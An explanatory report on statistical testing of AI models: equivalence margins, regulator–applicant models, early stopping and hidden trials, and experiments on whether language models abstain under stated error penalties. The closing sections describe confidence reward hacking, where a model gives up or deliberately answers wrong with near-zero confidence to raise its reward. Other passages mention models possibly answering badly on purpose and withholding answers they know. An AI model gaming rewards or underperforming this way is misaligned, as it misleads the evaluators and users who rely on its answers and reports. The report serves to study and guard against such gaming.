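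*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applies this to AI safety, comparing models' safety scores with and without scaffolds, the software that organises a model's work into steps or divides it among several copies. The margin is 2 percentage points, which the researchers considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Only 4 of 12 comparisons showed equivalence. In the other 8, the data either showed a larger difference or couldn't rule one out. One scaffold's overall effect was statistically significant but also equivalent to zero within the margin, so it was probably real but too small to matter.

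A small sample makes these tests harder for a developer to pass. If the old and new chatbots each gave 5 harmful answers to 100 prompts, the 90% interval for the difference would extend about 5.1 points either way, so the developer couldn't claim equivalence within 2 points even though the measured rates are identical. If each gave 50 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts, the interval would extend about 1.6 points either way, and the developer could claim equivalence.

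The developer could still make equivalence easier to show by choosing a wide margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, avoids this choice by calculating the smallest margin at which its data would show equivalence. An evaluator could ask the developer for the same figure and compare it with a margin the evaluator has set.

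### A regulator's bet with an applicant

The tests so far treat the applicant as someone who happens to show up with data. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, also ask who will apply. In their model, a pharmaceutical company knows whether its drug works and the regulator doesn't:

1. The regulator announces a menu of licences. Each licence states how much profit the company may make for every possible trial result.
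2. The company picks a licence and pays for a trial, or stays out.
3. The trial produces data, which depend on how good the drug is.
4. The company may earn up to the amount that its licence gives for those data.

How well an approval test works depends on how much approval is worth to the applicant. Suppose a trial costs $10 million and an ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug loses $5 million on average by applying. If approval is worth $1 billion, it gains $40 million on average. Suppose companies then apply for every drug they have, with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one. If the effective ones have an 80% chance of approval, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective.

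To keep such companies out, the regulator must ensure that an ineffective drug earns, on average, no more than the trial costs. A licence's payout divided by that cost is then an e-value, a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Bates and colleagues prove that a menu keeps ineffective drugs unprofitable exactly when every licence on it is an e-value multiplied by the cost. These are also the menus that give the regulator the best worst-case outcome when it doesn't know how many applicants are bluffing.

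An e-value works like a bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. For the chatbot, the null hypothesis is that the harm rate is at least 5%. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied by 0.98/0.95 for each harmless answer and by 0.02/0.05 for each harmful one. On average, the stake stays the same if the true rate is 5% and shrinks if it is higher. The stake grows to 3.4 with 2 harmful answers to 100 prompts, and to 433 with 10 harmful answers to 500. The measured rate is 2% in both cases, but the larger sample gives much stronger evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

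A regulator can use this idea without capping profits at odd amounts. If approval is worth a fixed sum, a company that can choose any e-value does best with an all-or-nothing licence, which is an ordinary significance test. Its level is the cost of the trial divided by the value of approval, a ratio Aleksey Tetenov had already derived in 2016. With a $50 million trial and $10 billion in profit, the level is 0.5%.

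Bates and colleagues compare three simplified versions of the US Food and Drug Administration's standards of evidence. The last three columns show what a company would gain or lose on average by testing a placebo, if the trials cost $50 million in total.

| Evidence required | Placebo's chance of approval | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
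| Two significant trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Either of two trials significant | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The last standard is looser than the agency's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and insurers who won't pay for a doubtful drug. Companies also rarely know that a drug is useless.

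### Letting the applicant choose the trial size

Bates and colleagues mostly hold the size of the trial fixed, though they remark that a bluffer would prefer small trials, which cost less and leave more to chance. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) lets the applicant choose the size within limits. The applicant pays a fixed cost plus a cost per patient, earns a fixed revenue if the regulator approves the drug, and picks the size with the highest expected profit.

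They prove that an applicant whose drug is worse than the existing treatment always picks the smallest trial allowed. More patients would cost more and make approval less likely by making the drug's weakness clearer. If the drug is better than the existing treatment, more patients raise its chance of approval, and the applicant keeps adding them until the next one would cost more than it brings in.

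The paper also finds a critical significance level, at which a company whose drug is exactly as good as the existing treatment would break even on average by applying. Such a drug passes with a probability equal to the significance level, so the critical level is the cost of the smallest allowed trial divided by the revenue. At any stricter level, companies with worse drugs don't apply and there are no false passes, so tightening the test further only discourages good applicants. For a cancer drug with $5 billion in revenue, the paper puts the critical level between 10% and 20%, well above the customary 5%. A larger minimum trial raises the critical level by making it more expensive to apply with a worse drug, but it also raises the cost for companies with good drugs that would earn little.

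These results assume that the regulator knows costs and revenues, which vary widely. Hossain and colleagues give fixed costs for cancer drugs ranging from $150 million to $1 billion.

### What an applicant's choices reveal

A regulator can already learn something about how uncertain an applicant is from its decision to apply. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, consider applicants who are unsure whether their product works. If a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $25 million and the test has a 5% significance level, their formula implies that a profit-maximising applicant will apply only if it believes its product has at least a 37% chance of working. It also implies that at most 7.9% of approved products are ineffective. Applicants who dislike risk need more confidence before they apply.

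A regulator can learn more by offering a choice of tests. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) studies menus in which each contract has its own significance level, entry cost and reward. Suppose approval is worth $100 million under either of two contracts. The strict contract costs $20 million to enter and tests at the 1% level, which 59% of effective products would pass. The lenient one costs $43 million and tests at the 10% level, which 90% would pass.

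| Applicant's confidence that its product works | Expected profit, strict test | Expected profit, lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $27.4 million | $31 million |
| 40% | $4.2 million | −$1 million |

A confident applicant picks the lenient test and a doubtful one picks the strict test, so the choice reveals how confident the applicant is. An applicant that pretended to be less sure than it is would face a stricter test and earn less. The paper proves that every menu with this property corresponds to a convex curve of expected profits, with each contract as a tangent line. Savage found the same geometry for proper scores. The regulator needs to know the power of its test, and it loses much of its freedom if it can't vary the rewards.

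It is harder to get an applicant to report honestly how noisy the data are. *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) considers an applicant that states both the size of an effect and the standard deviation of the measurements before the experiment. One natural reward is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit the applicant's claim than "no effect". Suppose there is no effect and the standard deviation is 1, but the applicant claims an effect of 1. The reward then averages 1.55 times the cost of the experiment if the applicant claims a standard deviation of 0.8, but only 0.89 times the cost if it claims 1.25. An applicant with the burden of proof therefore gains by understating its uncertainty, as the "pass only if" rule would suggest.

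Ramdas's solution requires each contract to remain an e-value at every noise level, including those that contradict the applicant's report. In one version, the applicant states only the effect, and the reward depends on whether the measurement is closer to the stated effect or to zero. Stating the true effect maximizes the average reward at any noise level, so the regulator doesn't need to ask about the uncertainty.

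### When the regulator must prove danger

In all these models the applicant has the burden of proof, and an applicant without data gets nothing. Only some of the results carry over to an acceptance rule that presumes safety.

Applicants with bad products still prefer small samples, because more data makes failure more likely whichever side has the burden of proof. But when the applicant has it, a bad product has at most a 5% chance of passing, however small the trial. When the regulator has it, the chance can be 99%, as with the two-prompt test.

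By contrast, applicants with good products pay for more data in the models when they bear the burden of proof. When the evaluator presumes safety instead, the chatbot with a 2% harm rate passes 99.9% of the time with 20 prompts, so its developer would gain almost nothing from a larger test. Good and bad developers then both choose small samples, and the regulator can't learn anything from their choice of sample size.

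The cost of testing also stops keeping bad products out if a system passes unless someone proves it dangerous. In the models, cost keeps them out because an applicant must pay for a trial to have any chance of approval. When a developer can skip the test and still pass, a high cost discourages testing instead of bluffing. For the same reason, the limits that Shi, Bates and Wainwright derive no longer hold, and a menu of contracts can't separate applicants who are free to refuse every contract. The regulator could make approval depend on taking one of the contracts, but that would move the burden of proof back to the applicant.

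E-values are still mathematically valid, but they protect the developer. An e-value against the hypothesis that the harm rate is at most 5% limits how often a regulator wrongly fails a safe chatbot. It doesn't stop the developer of a dangerous chatbot from ending the test before much evidence has built up.

### Stopping early and hiding failed trials

A developer can also choose the sample size during the test, by watching the results and stopping when they look good. Suppose it plans 500 prompts for the chatbot with a 10% harm rate, under a rule that presumes safety, but checks after 100 and stops if the excess isn't yet significant. Its chance of passing is then at least 45%, compared with 0.5% if it had to run all 500.

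Presuming danger reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A chatbot exactly at the 5% limit has a 6.7% chance of passing if the developer may stop after 59 prompts without a harmful answer, or otherwise go on to 100 and pass with at most one. With unlimited checks and prompts, the chatbot would be certain to pass eventually.

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends the model of Bates and colleagues to applicants who can stop whenever they like. It shows that if the regulator pays at the end, bluffing is unprofitable under every stopping strategy exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process. An e-process is a running e-value whose average, if the null hypothesis is true, is at most 1 whatever stopping rule the applicant uses. Its chance of ever reaching 20 under the null is therefore at most 1 in 20,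 so a regulator can approve a product as soon as the e-value reaches 20 and still keep false passes to 5%.

The chatbot's betting stake from earlier is an e-process. It takes 97 harmless answers in a row to reach 20, compared with 59 in a test of fixed size, and each harmful answer cancels the gain from about 30 harmless ones. In exchange, the developer can check the results after every prompt without weakening the test.

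Chugg and colleagues also allow payments during the experiment, such as when a regulator lets a drug onto part of the market early. The regulator promises a payment for reaching each level of evidence. When each payment is divided by its level, the results must add up to no more than the entry cost. For a $10 million trial, the regulator could promise $10 million when the evidence first reaches 2 and another $100 million when it reaches 20. If the drug doesn't work, each promise costs at most $5 million on average. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) adds that a regulator may want to subsidise part of the cost of a successful trial, so that applicants with useful but less profitable products don't give up too soon.

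None of this helps if the applicant can run several trials and report only the best. When the evaluator presumes safety, the chatbot with a 10% harm rate has a 45% chance of passing a single 100-prompt test, but a 95% chance of passing at least one of five. When the evaluator presumes danger, a chatbot whose harm rate is exactly at the limit has a 4.8% chance of passing a single 59-prompt test, but a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten.

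Requiring two successful trials doesn't solve this either. A placebo succeeds in one trial in 40, so a company that could hide its failures would need 80 trials on average to get two successes. At $25 million each, the trials would cost $2 billion, still much less than the $10 billion a successful drug might earn.

Pre-registration deals with hidden trials by making the applicant announce each trial, its size and its planned analysis before it starts. Most of the models assume something similar. The menus of Shi, Wainwright and Bates are meant for experiments that are pre-registered or verified by outsiders, and Ramdas assumes a verifiable experiment because strategic manipulation of the data is "arguably impossible to handle". *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) instead looks for payment schedules that make concealing a finding unprofitable. Kaur notes that medicine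 came to require pre-registered trials with adequate power after disasters such as thalidomide.

Pre-registration is harder to enforce for a chatbot, since a developer can try 100 prompts in private for almost nothing. If the official test uses fresh prompts, the developer learns only the chatbot's approximate harm rate from a private rehearsal, and these models assume the developer already knows the true rate. If the official test reuses the rehearsal prompts, the developer can keep adjusting the chatbot until it passes.

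A minimum sample size is easier to enforce, but the evaluator has to decide what harm rate it wants to catch. An evaluator that presumes the chatbot is safe needs about 300 prompts for a 95% chance of catching one with a 10% harm rate, and about 5,600 for one with a 6% rate.

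## Do language models abstain as the stated penalties require?

An error penalty (L) discourages guessing only if models respond to it. Several research groups have tested whether they do by asking models the same questions under different stated rules.

### Why guessing pays on most benchmarks

Most benchmarks give a language model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that guessing is then a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the model's confidence in its answer.

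They compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

On an ordinary leaderboard, o4-mini would rank higher than GPT-5 mini, even though it was wrong nearly four times as often. If 1 point were deducted for each wrong answer, GPT-5 mini would score about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56. Kalai and colleagues also checked ten popular benchmarks and found that only WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, "I don't know" may earn less than an answer with factual errors.

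AA-Omniscience, a leaderboard run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, does subtract points for wrong answers. Its penalty is 1:

score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / questions

The medical exam from earlier, with 54 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 40 abstentions, would score 48 on the index. Guessing on the other 40 questions would lower that to about 28, and abstaining on every question would score 0. Ravikumar reports that only three of 36 models scored above zero when Jackson and colleagues introduced the index in 2025. The other 33 would have done at least as well by declining every question. Anthropic used the same formula in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, calling it "net score".

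### Stating the rule in the question

A penalty of 1 means that a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold is too low for medical advice and perhaps too high for a pub quiz, so Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule alongside each question. For a threshold of 75%, the added text states that the model should abstain if its probability of being right is below 75%, and that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. This creates the same incentives as a penalty of 3, since only the scale of the points differs. For a threshold of zero, the text states that the model should never abstain.

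With that last instruction, GPT-5 mini abstained on only 1.5% of the SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% with the same instruction. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, so abstaining on those questions had mostly avoided errors.

The main experiment tested four leading models of late 2025 at thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. The table shows their average scores per question on the penalty scale, where always abstaining scores 0. The figures for the two highest penalties are from the same experiment, as quoted in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026).

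| | No penalty (t = 0) | L = 1 (t = 50%) | L = 3 (t = 75%) | L = 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

At penalties of 3 and 9, a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher than all four models. Gemini 3 Pro's score of −1.50 means that it answered between 17% and 25% of all questions wrongly, even with a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer.

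Stating the penalty in the question improved scores. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

Open rubrics also changed whether reducing errors raised a model's score. Kalai and colleagues tried a simple method in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Without a stated rule, this cut the accuracy of all four models (Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer competing on accuracy would have dropped it. With a stated rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty, though at zero penalty, where abstaining is pointless, the researchers changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead.

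One weakness of open rubrics, which the paper acknowledges, is that people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. A model could learn to follow the rule in tests and still guess in ordinary use.

### Penalties of up to 100 points

Other researchers have found that models barely respond to penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, using a method called RiskEval. They varied the penalty for a wrong answer, up to 100 points, stated the scoring rule in the prompt, and asked the model for its confidence. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions that most models got wrong).

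With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 99%, but the models kept answering almost every question. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so a rise in confidence doesn't explain why they kept answering. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 51%, and its decisions matched what its stated confidence implied only 19% of the time. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made a negligible difference.

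Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions and counted an answer only if the stated confidence was above the threshold. This improved all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam. GPT-5 nano's score, divided by 1 + L to make penalties comparable, rose from −0.69 to −0.004. But all ten models still scored below zero at high penalties because their stated confidence was too high. GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points.

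Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, got much the same result with 11 models on GSM8K, GPQA and a set of medical exam questions. They announced penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and were wrong more than 10% of the time. At a penalty of 100, a model that is wrong on 10% of the questions loses at least 9 points per question on average.

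### Wording matters more than the threshold

Moon's experiment separates two things that could raise abstention, the threshold and the way the prompt offers the option to abstain. The main test covered 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three training stages of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The 500 questions came from two factual datasets, TriviaQA and PopQA. Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" to some prompts.

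| Prompt | Average abstention |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 4% |
| Question with the "I abstain" line | 54% |
| Permission to say "I don't know", no threshold | 55% |
| 75% threshold, in the wording of Kalai and colleagues | 20% |
| Same, after a request to keep the reply short | 9% |
| Same threshold, described as a loss of 3 points per mistake | 24% |
| 50% threshold with the "I abstain" line | 93% |
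| 75% threshold with the "I abstain" line | 91% |
| 90% threshold with the "I abstain" line | 92% |

At a 75% threshold, the added line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a higher threshold should raise abstention.

A model complies with a stated threshold if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right is above that threshold. Nobody can observe that probability directly, but Moon derives two checks that don't require it. A compliant model can't answer more questions as the threshold rises, and it can't decline a question at one threshold and then answer it at a higher one. Both checks apply whatever the model's probabilities are, as long as the threshold doesn't change them. Passing both doesn't prove compliance, since a model that always abstains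 also passes.

Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints failed the first check on average. They also failed the second on 13.5% of the questions, and the worst checkpoint, the final version of OLMo 3 7B, failed it on 40%. With the line, reversals were rare, so the flat 91–93% abstention rate could in principle be compliance by models that estimate their chance of being right at below 50% on nearly every question. At the 50% threshold, OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions, and when forced to answer those, it got 32% right. That average is below the threshold, but it includes questions that the model could answer well. If the checkpoints had followed calibrated estimates of their chances, they would have answered 46% of the questions on average.

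In a third test, Moon showed each checkpoint one of its own answers and stated the probability that it was right (say 70%), so the checkpoint did not have to estimate this itself. Moon then gave the threshold and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. A model that follows the rule would submit at a threshold of 50% and abstain at 90%. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the checkpoints averaged 0.037. They did somewhat better, at 0.18, when the prompt contained no actual question or answer. Among the larger models Moon tested, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31, but raising the threshold from 50% to 90% still changed their abstention rate on real questions by only about 3 points.

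A model can also abstain often but choose poorly which questions to answer. On 200 questions from a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA with a 75% threshold, OLMo 3 abstained 88% of the time, and all 24 of its answers were wrong.

### Paying for abstention

All of these penalties are for wrong answers. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also varied the reward for abstaining. In its test, the model first answers or abstains, and if it abstains, it must then give its best guess. These guesses show how many times the model abstained when its best guess was right.

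The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. The break-even confidence, calculated from the announced points, is the level above which answering has a higher expected score than abstaining.

| Right / wrong / abstain | Break-even confidence | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 10% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 6% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 9% |
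| +1 / −1 / +40 | never answer | 78% | 32% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had no visible effect on GPT-5 mini, although it should have made the model far more cautious. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 had a large effect, and the model withheld almost a third of the answers it would have got right. To maximise its points, it would have had to stop answering altogether, because abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1.

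GPT-5 mini's error rate on the questions it answered fell from 42% to 29%. An evaluator who looked only at this error rate would reward the change.

A test can reward abstention too much without using extreme values. Suppose a test of 100 questions gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0.9 for an abstention and none for a wrong answer. For a model that is 80% sure of every answer, the expected score is 80 points if it answers every question and 90 if it answers none. Rewarding abstention this much is appropriate if, compared with abstaining, a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If the evaluator chose 0.9 merely to discourage guessing, the test rewards the model for withholding useful answers.

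Zong and colleagues' full method combines a moderate reward for abstaining, a request that the model state its confidence, and a short list of principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They tested it on 15 combinations of model and question set, and measured how much more often the model withheld wrong answers than right ones. In 14 of the 15, the full method did better on this measure than announced payoffs and a confidence request without the principles. Without the confidence request, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the PopQA questions instead of 56%, and withheld more right answers. For that model, though, ranking its answers by stated confidence and keeping the top ones did slightly better than the full method.

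### Confidence as a cause of abstention

The weak response to penalties might suggest that abstention has nothing to do with a model's uncertainty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found otherwise. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and put them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model in four phases:

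1. The models had to answer, and the researchers measured their confidence in each answer.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. Low confidence in the first phase predicted abstention in the second, with an effect about ten times as large as that of alternative explanations such as the topic of the question.
3. The researchers changed the confidence inside Gemma 3. They compared its internal activity on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, and added the difference to its activity on other questions, or subtracted it. Boosting confidence reduced abstention, and suppressing it increased abstention.
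4. The prompt told the models to pick an answer, rate their confidence and abstain if it was below a stated threshold. Abstention rose with the threshold.

The third phase is the strongest evidence because only the internal signal changed while the question and instructions stayed the same, but it covers just one model. The researchers also excluded Llama 3.1 70B from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the results describe only models that abstained more often.

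The models also did not apply the stated threshold accurately. Moon notes that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. Each question had four options, so the most likely option always had at least a 25% chance of being right, and a model following the threshold should never have abstained.

### Why the results differ

Kumaran and colleagues' finding is compatible with the others if a model's confidence affects which questions it declines and the stated penalty has little effect on how many it declines. GPT-4o could have declined the 47% of questions it was least sure of and still have used the wrong confidence threshold for the stated penalty. In RiskEval, the models abstained so rarely that confidence could have had little effect on their answers.

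The prompts also differed in how much they left to the model. Kumaran and colleagues gave a threshold and explained how to apply it, while Wang and colleagues gave only a penalty, so the model had to derive the threshold, which is 99% for a penalty of 100. This difference can't fully explain the results, because Moon's checkpoints ignored an explicit threshold. The frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did respond to the same wording, so size or training probably matters too.

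The experiments also differ in whether abstaining earns anything, and it earned 0 in both of those where models almost never abstained. Moon suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstention at all matters more than the amount. This would explain why the checkpoints treated 50% and 90% credit alike. But GPT-5 mini's reaction to a 40-point reward shows that the amount can matter when it is extreme. None of these groups varied wording, credit and model size together, so it isn't clear which of the three matters most.

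GPT-5 mini appears in several of the experiments, and how often it abstained varied widely. On PopQA, it abstained on 3% of the questions when Zong and colleagues just asked them, and on 71% when they added that it could say "I don't know" if uncertain. With the same addition, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite abstained on 30% and Llama 3 8B on 99.8%.

### What a high abstention rate can hide

In these experiments, the researchers mostly found models answering when the scoring rule favored abstaining, rather than strategic vagueness, where models decline questions they could answer because the rule rewards it. An evaluator who adds a moderate error penalty to a benchmark of factual questions therefore has more reason to worry about guessing than about models withholding answers they know.

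The risk is greater when the developer chooses the prompt. In Moon's experiment, the 12 checkpoints were right on about 47% of the questions when they had to answer all of them. With the 75% threshold and the "I abstain" line, they were right on 84% of the questions they answered, but they answered only 9% of them. If a developer's acceptance rule were based only on accuracy on answered questions, the developer could nearly double the result by adding one sentence to the prompt, without making the model more capable. The sentence would look like a sensible safety measure, and the developer might have meant it as one.

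Reporting coverage alongside accuracy would expose the change but wouldn't show whether the abstentions were justified. Forcing the model to answer the questions it declined gives a rough test of that. GPT-5 mini would have been right on about 9% of the SimpleQA questions it declined, which suggests that it was really uncertain. But when Zong and colleagues invited it to say "I don't know" on PopQA, it declined 53% of the questions it would have answered correctly. A model could in principle also answer badly on purpose in the forced round, so the check is stronger if the forced answers earn full credit.

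### Applying the threshold outside the model

Since models apply thresholds badly, the evaluator can apply them instead. Moon first had each checkpoint answer every question. In a separate chat, the checkpoint then judged whether its answer was true, and Moon recorded the probability it gave to "true". Moon used questions with known answers to convert this probability into a realistic chance of being right. An answer counted only if that chance was above the threshold.

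By design, coverage now fell as the threshold rose, from 46% of questions at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With abstention credit equal to the threshold, the method beat the "I abstain" line by 0.067 points per question at 50% and by 0.006 at 90%, with no clear difference at 75%.

Those results used known answers from the same set of questions. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the method answered 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than always abstaining. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line at the 50% threshold. The unconverted probabilities also scored worse than always abstaining at 75%. An evaluator would therefore need questions with known answers for each new subject. The method also relies on the model's self-assessment, so a model trained to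 understate its confidence could abstain as much as before.

### Building the penalty into training

Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that prompts can't override training that never rewarded abstention, so they changed the training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, includes a penalty for errors in the model's training reward. They trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, using a different penalty for each copy.

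With no penalty, the model answered everything and was wrong about 15% of the time. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its error rate fell below 2%. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles at one stage, but this later fell to about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which earns 0 points.

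A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed the same pattern on competition mathematics. Training with a penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75% and raised abstention from almost nothing to 34%. If each mistake loses 10 points, the score per 100 problems rises from about −25 to about +35.

The trained models may abstain too much. Mohamadi and colleagues took the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 and, whenever it abstained, asked it again until it gave an answer, up to 64 times in all. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About four in five of the recovered answers were right, while a penalty of 1 requires only a 50% chance of being right to justify answering. Part of the gain comes from the extra attempts, but the model had clearly declined puzzles it could solve.

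Training for one penalty also doesn't teach a model to follow whatever penalty the prompt states. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single mathematics model with varying penalties between 0 and 10, stated in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points as the stated penalty increased from 0 to 10, compared with 34 points for models trained separately at each penalty.

Moon found a similar problem after training OLMo 3 to apply thresholds of 50% and 90%. At an untrained threshold of 30%, the model should have answered more questions than at 50%, but it answered 17% instead of 31%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. In both versions, whether the model abstained depended on the exact prompt. At a 75% threshold, the first version answered 1% of the questions, but it answered more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to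 a few words".

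## Training models with rewards for stated confidence

Models trained to abstain under one penalty adapt poorly to different penalties. A developer can instead train a model to answer every question and state its confidence, so users can apply any threshold afterwards. This works well with some rewards, but others teach the model to give up on hard questions.

### Rewarding an answer and a confidence together

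In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each question several times, and a program gives each attempt a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess is not penalized. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions about short passages of text. The trained model got 63% of the test questions right, but its stated confidence was close to certainty nearly every time.

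The developer can discourage such claims by asking the model for an answer and a confidence c, and making the reward depend on both. The reward is f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. If the reward is the negative Brier score, f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c².

### Why a proper score is not enough

The Brier score is proper, so a forecaster who can't affect the outcome does best by reporting what they believe. But a model chooses the answer its confidence refers to, so it can make sure that answer is wrong. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting a question right. If it tries its best and reports 70%, it earns −0.09 when it is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, or −0.21 on average. If it writes nonsense and reports 0%, its confidence is perfectly calibrated and it earns 0.

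Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds 1 point for a right answer. If p is the model's chance of being right, an honest attempt now earns

p − p(1 − p) = p²

on average, which always rises with p. For the 70% question it is 0.49, so trying is clearly better than giving up.

A developer who cares especially about calibration might double the Brier penalty and leave the point for a right answer as it is. The average for an honest attempt is then

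p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p

which is negative whenever p is below 50%. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score makes the problem worse. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt. Giving up with a confidence of 0 earns 0 in every column.

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | 1 point + Brier score | 1 point + doubled Brier score | 1 point + logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
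| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

With the logarithmic score, a model gets a higher expected reward by giving up on any question it has less than about a 65% chance of answering correctly. With the doubled Brier score, the threshold is 50%, the same as in a test that allows abstention and has an error penalty of 1. A developer who sets that penalty has decided that the model should decline questions below the threshold, but one who doubles the Brier score to improve calibration probably hasn't considered whether it should.

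### The best-effort condition

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. They set three conditions for a reward that gives no incentive for it:

1. Interpretability: the reward for a right answer rises with stated confidence, and the reward for a wrong answer falls.
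2. Proper scoring: whatever the model's chance of being right, it maximises its expected reward by stating that chance.
3. Best effort: the expected reward for an honest attempt rises with the chance of being right.

They prove that the second condition implies the first, so best effort is the only real addition to a proper score. It is also easy to check, because a proper reward satisfies it, at least in a weak form that allows ties, if a right answer with a confidence near 0 earns at least as much as a wrong answer with the same confidence. With RLCR, both earn 0. With the doubled Brier score, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0, so a model that will probably answer wrong can earn more on average by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence near 0.

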